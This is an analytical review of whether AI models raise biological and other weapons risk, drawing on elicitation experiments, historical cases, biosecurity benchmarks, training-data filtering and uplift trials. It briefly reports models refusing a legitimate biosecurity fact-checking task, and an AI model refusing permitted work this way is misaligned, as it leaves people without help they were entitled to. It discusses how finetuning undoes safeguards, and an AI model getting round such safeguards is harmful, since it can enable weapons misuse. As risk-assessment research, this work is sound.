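The group with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100 and the group without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. As a baseline, Esvelt graded a 2010 magazine article in the same way. It scored 36, so neither group did much better than what was already on the web.

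With only two people in one group, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference. A rank-based test, for instance, could reach the usual 5% threshold only if both people without AI scored above all ten others, or below all ten. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help, and even weaker evidence that it did harm.

In a second comparison, Esvelt questioned Sonnet himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks, and submitted the model's own summary after 15 minutes. The summary scored 80, while one from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 under the same conditions. Most participants had accepted Sonnet's early mistakes, whereas Esvelt kept asking it to reconsider. So Sonnet could work out much of the answer, but people who did not already know the answer failed to get it from the model.

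Esvelt proposes four stages from this, defined by who is asking:

1. The model can't reason correctly about the danger even when an expert who knows of it asks.
2. It can when such an expert asks.
3. It can when an expert in the field who does not know of the danger asks.
4. It can when somebody without skills asks.

Haiku was at the first stage and Sonnet at the second, while the third and fourth were hypothetical. Even at the fourth stage a person asks the question, so none of the stages involves an AI that looks for dangers by itself.

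The order is close to true by definition, since someone who knows the answer should find it easier to get it out of a model than someone who doesn't. In practice, how long a model family stays at each stage matters more. If the gap between the second and third stages is long, tests by informed experts would give developers an early warning. Two models and one danger are too little evidence to tell how long the gap is, and Esvelt warns that a new model could skip a stage.

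It is also unclear whether Sonnet reached the second stage unaided. Esvelt acknowledges that an informed questioner may leak information unintentionally, and that knowing which tangents to avoid almost certainly raised the score.

The danger of mirror bacteria was also unusually hard to foresee. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article at first doubted that the bacteria could flourish in the wild, and many changed their minds only after extensive investigation. Some other danger might be much easier for a model to predict.

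A developer who knew in advance about the report ran an even smaller pilot, in which another leading model also seemed to fall short of the third stage. Nobody can simply repeat the experiment with current models, because they may have learned about the report in training or could look it up. Sonnet 3.5 is two years old and far weaker than current models, so its failure to help uninformed experts does not show what current models could do.

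A proper replication would need another danger that is still secret and experts willing to test models under secure conditions. Esvelt suggests automating part of this work. Some models would hold many different conversations with a new model. Biologists would train other models to detect a particular secret danger, and those models would check the transcripts for it. This would cover more dangers than the public list, but it would still depend on a list, because each checking model could detect only a danger its trainers already knew about.

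### Familiar routes and stale lists

One view is that most harm will come from familiar routes for years. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research, released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, that found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025) lists a conference talk by Brian Donohue, of the security company Red Canary, subtitled "Forever Techniques and the Illusion of Change". Attackers also have little economic reason to develop a new route when an old one still works.

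However, this evidence comes from cases where people already knew what to look for, so an attack that nobody recognised as one would not be in the data. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts partly because the accounts had enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, and analysts who sort behaviour into a set of categories will usually find one that more or less fits.

The opposing view is that lists of known threats go stale because new technology gives attackers new targets. The spread of AI systems is the obvious recent example. MITRE now keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and MITRE (2026) has developed exercises in which defenders practise against prompt injection. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 66 techniques in ATLAS. Each is graded by the strength of its evidence, and the lowest grade, "feasible", only requires that the technique has worked in a research or academic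 setting. ATLAS can go stale more slowly because it includes techniques that attackers may not have used yet, but it can't include those that no researcher has tried.

Mirror bacteria are a stronger example, because a few years earlier most experts would have accepted a list of biological dangers that left them out. But it was people who added this danger to the list, after a long investigation. The example shows that lists of threats can be incomplete, but it is no evidence that AI will complete them.

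The two views are compatible, because the first is about where most of the harm will come from and the second is about what a list-based test can miss. The first view has better support for cyberattacks over the next few years. The record of biological attacks is too short to support either view, and a single new biological danger could matter more than all the familiar ones.

### If the list never grew

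The argument about known routes doesn't depend on this dispute. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 known routes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then 9.5%. If AI raises the chance for each route to 3 in 1,000, the overall chance rises to 26%, even with no new routes.

If AI also added ten new routes, each as dangerous as the old ones had become, the total would rise from 26% to 28%. If it instead added a single route with a 10% chance of disaster, the total would be 33%. The effect of new routes therefore depends less on their number than on whether one is much more dangerous than the rest. In both cases, the increased danger of the old routes accounts for the rise from 9.5% to 26%.

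A new route also becomes a known one once somebody publishes it. Mirror bacteria became a known route in December 2024, when they were still only theoretical, and the argument about known routes has applied to them since.

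## Past attempts to build weapons from public knowledge

Before AI could help, people who tried to build weapons from public knowledge had very different results, even though anyone could read the same accounts. Their cases are some of the only evidence of what an attacker needs beyond written information. Each case involved a different mix of specific knowledge, general problem solving and practice, and there are too few cases to estimate a success rate.

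### Three physicists and the open literature

The closest historical test of general ability without specific knowledge took place at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons. From May 1964 to April 1967, the laboratory had young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. They had little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "Nth country" was the unknown next country that might build a bomb.

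The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates when it began. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but the physicists worked on it part-time for about three years, a total of three person-years. The committee overseeing them communicated with them only in writing, because even a raised eyebrow might have given them a hint.

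They produced a complete design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, the physicists knew that a bomb could be built and had access to two decades of published research on related subjects. Anyone who follows a known route has the same kind of advantage. In at least this one case, general ability and a good library were enough to replace experience at the design stage.

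But the three physicists were unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory chose its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment matters for the argument about AI because a model that is good at general problem solving might give some of that ability to people who lack it. The comparison is loose, though, because the physicists could judge their own reasoning, while an untrained person would have to judge a model's.

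The team passed one stage of the five-stage model and assumed the others, so the experiment left most of the route untested. Nobody built anything, and even the final "test" was hypothetical. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories and factories. A typical estimate for the plant to make the nuclear material was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it, including wages for several hundred people.

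It is also unclear how well the laboratory isolated them. They could use its computers and its library of unclassified reports, and the summary report discusses "possible security leaks," but what they were is still secret. The experiment had only one team, so it can't show how often others would have succeeded.

Frank said at the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

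### A cult with money and trained staff

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, tried to make unconventional weapons and was willing to spend millions of dollars on them. It recruited talented scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers (CTC Sentinel, 2026). According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

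Aum Shinrikyo carried out a series of biological attacks over several years from 1990, none of which appears to have harmed anyone. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed former members of the cult and produced the best account of its failure, CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig stresses practice, saying that biological work of this kind requires "a hands-on feel". The cult's lead biologist had trained in a neighbouring field. Danzig thought that suitable training alone was more useful in the chemical work than in the biological work.

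The cult had problems besides a lack of practice. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. They also shelved the weapons programmes several times because they feared the police, even though the police were, in the study's words, "remarkably lax". A knowledgeable adviser, human or artificial, might have caught some of the technical mistakes, but it is not clear that one would have stopped the leaders from exaggerating their progress or shelving the programmes out of fear.

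Bleek calls Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that several things went wrong and others would probably have stopped the cult if those had not. The case is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation, and it is hard to say how close a better-run group might have come. Bleek thinks the cult struggled as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult.

By contrast, the letters that spread disease in the United States in 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports investigators' conclusion that the perpetrator had the relevant expertise and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The comparison fits Danzig's emphasis on practice. But Bleek knows of no other non-state attempts of this type, and two cases that differ in many ways can't show how much any one difference mattered.

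### Ouagrham-Gormley on unwritten skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that know-how and organisation explain most failures. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. She argues that they struggled to build teams that had the right skills, shared what they learned and stayed together long enough to use it, and that access to materials, documents or equipment seldom limited them.

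The strongest evidence in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* comes from the Soviet programme, where one institute designed a weapon and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a production plant elsewhere. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments.

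This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the documents stayed the same and progress came after the people arrived. It also suggests that written instructions are not enough, even for a plant with professional staff and state backing. However, the staff were trying to produce a military weapon on a large scale, and an attacker with smaller aims might not face all the same problems.

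Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between tacit knowledge held by individuals, by teams and by organisations. Individuals may not know that they have it. In a team, no single member has all of it, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. In an organisation, it is embedded in how the organisation works. An AI that explains a procedure well would at best replace part of the tacit knowledge that individuals hold. She adds that people without training can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that they have to adapt even correct advice to the place where they use it.

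Four scholars reviewed the book, and she replied, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). They praised it, but one of them, Jacques Hymans, objected that she never properly defines success. She treats South Africa's programme as a failure, but it did produce the assassination weapons it was mainly set up to make.

She replied that success means a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and conceded that this definition should have been in the main text instead of a footnote. By that standard, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. The standard suits a study of military programmes, but is less useful for judging whether a route is feasible for someone who would be satisfied with less. The 2001 letters might not meet it.

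Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book says. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some directors and politicians overcame the obstacles. That may well be true, but the answer shows how flexible her explanation is. Her framework has eight factors, from management style to foreign assistance, and only five programmes to test them on, so the cases can't show how much each factor matters.

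These cases also do not establish how often small programmes fail. Iraq, South Africa and Aum were not comparable or independent attempts, but even if they had been, three failures out of three would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Aum is also the only terrorist group in the book, and Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges in her reply that it operated more like a state than most such groups do.

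### Brent and McKelvey on a self-taught attacker

Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published in December 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that safety assessments of AI models rely too heavily on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop people from building weapons. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training and learned mostly from the internet, yet built a working bomb and used it in 2011.

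*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises how Brent and McKelvey use the case. According to his notes, the attacker had to choose between alternatives, adapt to practical constraints and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. So he did more than follow instructions, and he did it without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the virus laboratory work they are worried about.

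One success refutes the claim that nobody can do demanding technical work without an apprenticeship, but it doesn't show how many people could. We should expect one success if ten people try with a 10% chance each, and also if 1,000 people try with a 0.1% chance each. We know about this man because he succeeded. Much of the detail comes from his own manifesto, which he wrote partly to instruct sympathisers, and he had reasons to make himself look competent.

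The case also comes from a different field. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on living organisms being sensitive to handling and unpredictable, which a success with explosives doesn't address.

The case also involved no AI. If determined people could already teach themselves from the internet, the barrier without AI was lower than many supposed, which leaves less room for AI to help such people. The case supports concern about AI only if we also assume that a model would help less determined or less able people achieve what he achieved through persistence.

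Brent and McKelvey offer more direct evidence on that point. They questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task chosen as a test case, and judged the guidance accurate. These models are now far behind the best, so knowledge that can be put into words is probably even less of an obstacle today. But nobody carried out the instructions, and the two sides disagree about whether a novice could have done so.

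Part of the disagreement is about how to define tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the scientist Michael Polanyi. Brent and McKelvey break such knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model can describe each one. By their definition, anything it can describe is no longer tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to narrow definitions of this kind because they count only the know-how that could be written down. If a model explains a piece of know-how clearly, that piece can be put into words, but it may not be all that the work requires.

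Later reviews have not settled whether AI can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says general-purpose AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers.

### From weeks of practice to years

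Treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier may be a mistake. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026) instead arranges laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, as SecureBio estimates it |
| --- | --- |
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
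| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

SecureBio accepts that the slow skills are real barriers for novices, but argues that people overestimate the overall barrier by lumping them together with quick ones. Separating the two makes the dispute more testable. The Soviet plant's three years of adaptation fit the "months to years" row of SecureBio's table, so Ouagrham-Gormley's best case is consistent with it. She and SecureBio disagree about whether a would-be attacker needs the slow skills at all.

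Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their conclusion depends heavily on this claim, which outsiders can hardly check because the evidence would be dangerous to publish.

More public evidence supports the claim that basic skills are easy to learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people have such skills, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most students have teachers, equipment and protocols that already work. The figures also leave out everyone who gave up. The learning times in the table are the judgements of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, who may have forgotten how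 hard the skills were to learn.

Abi Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, not reading. Olvera adds that it includes muscle memory, which current AI training doesn't seem to capture. SecureBio's table is partial evidence against this, since it lists manual techniques among the quickest things to learn. Controlled trials in which novices do laboratory work with AI can test Olvera's argument more directly than any historical case.

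A model might help much more with some rows than with others. It can explain a common, documented failure, although the user still has to notice it. If a failure is undocumented, the model has nothing to look up and would have to rely on general problem solving, as the physicists at Livermore did.

### Failures nobody recorded

Aum's biological attacks went unrecognised at the time. Neighbours complained about one, and the police collected samples but didn't test them until after the 1995 subway attack. Even then, Bleek explains, the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical programme because it had produced casualties. Apparently nobody questioned key members in detail about the biological work until Danzig's team did so for a study that CNAS published in 2011. If the cult had broken up in 1994, the outside world might never have learned of that work.

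Other groups may have tried and failed without leaving a trace. If historians discovered 20 more failures comparable to the three small programmes in Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the highest success rate consistent with the record would fall from 63% to 12%. That would support her view that the work is hard. But it would also mean that nearly eight times as many groups had been willing to try as the record now shows. AI that made the work easier would then be more dangerous, because more groups could benefit from it.

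Willingness also depends on the alternatives and on what people believe. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, points out that a terrorist group has little reason to spend years on an uncertain weapon when a conventional attack would work within days. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". His cult's failures led Asahara to suspect that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If people believe AI has made a route easy, more of them may try it, whether or not they are right.

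## Tests that separate stored knowledge from problem solving

Historical cases can't show how much of an attacker's success came from knowing the right facts and how much from general ability, because the same people supplied both. Researchers have more control over an AI model. They can ask it for facts, ask it questions whose answers are hard to look up, or give it software and a task with several stages. They can also train a model without certain material and see what it can still do. The distinction matters for safeguards because a developer can leave facts out of a model, but leaving out reasoning would make it worse at nearly everything.

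### Recall questions

Recall questions are the easiest to write and mark, but a model can get one right without knowing the answer. WMDP-Bio, a public test that many safety researchers use, has four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless by itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that scores 50% could therefore know very little about the subject.

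To get round this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options side by side.

Another approach is to test knowledge that few people have. SecureBio's test of this kind has 96 questions, which models answer in their own words. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 53% on it in April 2026, higher than every expert except one who had answered only two questions. But some of the questions require designing an experiment or reasoning about a mechanism, so the test partly measures problem solving.

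Testing recall also reveals little about whether a model can help someone who is stuck. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that a central aim of SecureBio's work in 2025 was to build tests that go beyond "does the model know biology".

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, is about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes an experiment and asks what the problem was or what to do next. SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of nearly six years' research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322 questions,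 221 of them with an image. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of virologists beaten |
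| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% on average | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every virologist, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. More recently, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model outscored all its predecessors on three of four knowledge tests. Scores from different organisations are not always comparable. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the full virology test has 279 questions, not 322, and uses only those without images. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions.

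The virologists do this kind of work for a living and can't be failing at four-fifths of it, so their low scores need another explanation. Each answer in the key is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contain the views of so many experts. A model that scores 52% therefore agrees with the panel more often than a person who scores 22%, but the scores don't show that it is more than twice as good at virology. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is no longer obvious which answer is right for those questions.

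The test doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from problem solving either. Its questions are hard for a person to answer with a search engine, but that doesn't mean a model has to work the answers out. It may have absorbed the pieces from thousands of papers, forum posts and patents, and SecureBio's own explanation is similar.

The timing fits that explanation. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, months before the first models that reason at length before they answer. Much of the early lead over experts therefore probably came from breadth of knowledge. The source of the later gains is less clear, because newer models usually have both better reasoning and better training data. Giving one model the same questions with and without extended reasoning would help separate the effects of reasoning and training data.

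One objection is that someone who can ask such detailed questions already has much of an expert's knowledge. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that manuals and the models can get a beginner far enough to need expert advice. This is plausible, though the scores can't confirm it because no beginners took part in producing them. Other researchers have since had beginners use models on the same kind of test.

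### Agents in a workflow

In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can choose and run specialised biological software, which usually takes expertise. They used four closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. All seven were released between February and April 2026.

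In the first part of the study, 32 questions asked directly which program would suit a given purpose, and another 29 put the choice inside a realistic workflow. The seven agents could search the web, so the questions did not test stored knowledge alone. Many agents scored at or near 80% on the direct questions, whether they chose from a list of 53 programs or had to name one themselves. All seven did worse on the workflow questions.

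Some of the drop came from closed models declining to answer, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The two sets contained different questions, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow set may have been harder, so the drop doesn't establish that the agents had the knowledge but couldn't apply it. Giving agents the same choice with and without the surrounding context would be a fairer comparison. The sets were also small. With 32 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between the best agents are weak evidence that one is better.

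In the second part, the agents had to operate two programs on their own. Most of those that tried could do it, but few succeeded every time. In failed attempts, the agent had often understood what the software was for but then made a single mistake, such as mishandling data. Two of the models that Lee and colleagues expected to be among the most capable refused so often in one of the two case studies that the results are weak evidence of their ability.

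The most useful part of the design for separating knowledge from problem solving was a series of prompts with increasing amounts of biological information, meant to represent users with more expertise. If the agents had failed for lack of specific knowledge, the extra information should have helped. It did in some cases, but not reliably, and in one case many models seemed to do worse with it. That suggests careful execution was the main difficulty. But Lee and colleagues point out that the details they added would not have prevented the agents' particular mistakes. The result is therefore some evidence that these agents did not need more biological information, but it does not apply to tasks where a missing fact is the obstacle.

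SecureBio saw something similar in GPT-5.5, which reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes when it used software. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such mistakes, and doing so would not require teaching a model more biology. Lee and colleagues also think a person checking the agent's work could have prevented many of the failures, though they did not test this. If they are right, tests of agents working alone understate what a person and an agent could do together. The tests could also overstate what agents can do, because all the work took place on computers and nobody checked whether the results would be useful in a laboratory.

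### Models that never read the material

All these tests are ways to infer where an existing model's answers come from. O'Brien and colleagues took a more direct approach by changing what the model could know. They trained several language models from scratch, with the same design and amount of text, but removed documents about dual-use biology (work that can be used for good or harm) from the training data of some of them. Their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing something hazardous.

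The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subjects. They did no better than chance when the test hid the answer choices. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though the best methods of suppressing knowledge after training reduced scores further. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

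Filtering was also more durable than the alternatives. Developers usually add safeguards after the main stage of training, and anyone with a copy of the model can often undo them with a little additional training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much additional training.

So specific knowledge can be separated from general ability, at least in models like these. But these models had limited general ability to lose. They have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they passed 50% on the full public test, a few points above the score from always choosing the longest answer, and didn't train them to follow instructions or use tools. A leading model has far more ability in neighbouring areas of biology, and filtering might damage some of it. O'Brien and colleagues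 also warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

Filtered models still did well on questions about the removed subjects when they received the relevant text, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

It is less clear how much ability the filtered models had. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the text at hand, so the models needed little more than reading comprehension. The experiment doesn't show that a filtered model could solve a hard problem in a field it had never read about. A much stronger model might be able to, but that would need a separate test.

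O'Brien and colleagues add that a model offers limited uplift when it finds information that people could easily find themselves. This is true only if the model contributes only facts.

### Follow-ups in 2026

A model that is good enough at solving problems might work out what its developers left out of its training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of different sizes on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

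Filtering hardly changed the models' performance on non-viral proteins but made them worse on viral ones, where the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. On one prediction task, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models' performance on viral proteins by only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% for other proteins. The interval excludes zero, so the filtered models had apparently learned something about viral proteins from other, sometimes related, proteins.

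For these models, general learning replaced part of the missing knowledge, and increasing their size did not close the gap. That is mildly reassuring about filtering, but it doesn't settle the question for language models, which can reason in steps and look things up, while the protein models only make predictions about sequences. Maiwald and colleagues also found that the protection did not last if someone trained the models further on relevant data.

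Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the protection last longer by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout training, in addition to filtering. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and their model was even smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues.

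### Why the two kinds of help need different safeguards

Filtering training data works better for some things than for others. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a general tendency can arise without any particular document. If so, filtering would work even less well for general problem solving, which a model learns from mathematics, computer code, ordinary science and many other sources.

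Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 5% chance of passing a hard stage without a model. A model that only supplies facts raises this to 10%, one that only helps solve problems raises it to 20%, and one that does both raises it to 40%. Removing the facts from the last model would usefully cut the chance from 40% to 20%, but the novice would still be four times as likely to succeed as without a model. Removing them might achieve even less if the novice could find the facts elsewhere.

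To limit the rest of the help a model can give, developers have to control how people use it, for instance by restricting access, training it to refuse certain requests and monitoring conversations. These measures can cover reasoning as well as facts, but they work best when the model stays on the developer's computers. Filtering the training data is attractive for an open-weight model because the protection is part of the model itself.

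Other proposals keep the knowledge but restrict access to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a closed model and give only trusted users a database of the missing information. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model, so the developer can produce versions with and without it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to refuse hazardous questions unless the developer's own system adds a special marker. The paper acknowledges that keeping the knowledge is a risk if someone gets past this mechanism, and treats the method as one layer of protection among several. All three proposals address a model's stored knowledge, so none would stop it from reasoning about facts that a user already has.

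Refusals can cover more, but they also interfere with legitimate work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the manuscript by hand.

### From a score to a risk

That review mostly concerns the gap between the results of biosecurity tests and an estimate of real-world risk. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) had made the most detailed case that this gap is large in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that showing AI increases biological risk takes both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account, and that existing studies fell short on both. Access to information is usually only an early part of the path to harm. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and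 practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how help with information affects these later stages. They called for analysis of the whole path instead of tests of biological ability alone.

They also concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated, because the studies of language models they reviewed used models from 2023 and 2024. The objection about the missing stages still holds, because a higher score on a written test provides no more information about those stages than a lower one did.

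Another recommendation from Peppin and colleagues, to shift attention from general-purpose models as a whole towards models built or adapted for biology, looks weaker now. In RAND's test, general-purpose models chose and operated the specialised software, and their failures often had little to do with biology. If much of the help that models give comes from general problem solving, a policy that covers only biological models would miss it.

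*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined the evaluations of eight AI companies and found that they relied most often on public tests, on which models had quickly reached top scores. These tests nearly always leave out complications of real work, so it is hard to say what a top score implies. Models can still improve on the 52% score on the virology test, but they have already passed the human score.

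The people who build and use these tests acknowledge their limits. SecureBio writes that its virology test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research. *Beam Model Technical Report* says the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological harm requires physical work, so the organisation expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually rather than at one clear threshold.

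People also may not use a model that scores highly. In 2025 SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model for laboratory work.

The evaluators argue that an attacker may lack expert advice, and that it is useful to know when a model can provide it. Low scores were especially informative, because a model that tries to answer troubleshooting problems and can't solve them is unlikely to be much help with them, whatever the other stages involve. High scores are weaker evidence, because an attack can still fail for many other reasons. The best models now beat every expert tested, so developers can no longer use the virology test, a fairly inexpensive source of reassurance, to rule out this kind of help.

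*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Many tasks were no longer informative, but recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. This counts against the idea that scores are rising only because models have learned more trivia. The relevance of those difficult tasks is still theoretical, though. Evidence for it would have to show that people who use higher-scoring models succeed more often at the work itself.

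## Controlled trials of planning and computer-based biology

In an uplift trial, researchers split participants into two groups, preferably at random, and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet. Graders then mark the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. If the split was random, a difference in average marks too large to be luck must come from having AI.

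Such a trial measures the effect of access to a model, not the most an ideal user could achieve with it. Participants who ask poor questions or ignore good advice still count as part of the AI group. This is a strength when studying misuse, because an attacker would also have to get useful help out of the model. A test of the model alone, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, omits that step. Participants in the trials below produce a written answer, code or a plan, while separate trials cover physical laboratory work.

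### How a trial can mislead

Refusals make a model look less useful than it is. If a model doubles the marks of everyone it helps but refuses to help half of the group using it, the group's average rises by only 50%. Some developers therefore give participants a version without safeguards. This better estimates how much the model could help someone who got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the public version helps.

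A small trial can miss a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average person with AI would do better than at least about 79% of the people without it. With nine in each group, the figure is about 92%. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't rule out a lot of uplift. If a small trial finds a significant effect, its estimate is probably too high, because only large differences reach significance.

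For testing the argument about known routes, an internet-only group is a better baseline than a group using an older model, because the argument is about what AI as a whole has changed. But an internet-only group is increasingly artificial. Search engines now show answers written by AI, which participants have to avoid, and a real attacker who couldn't use the newest model would probably use an older one.

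### Two trials from 2024

Two early trials found no significant effect from AI access. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of them, a RAND red-team exercise in which participants played the attacker. Thirty-six people worked in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Graders scored the teams' attack plans for viability. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone, and the plans had major flaws with or without AI. The exercise compared only 12 teams, and the models' refusals hindered participants.

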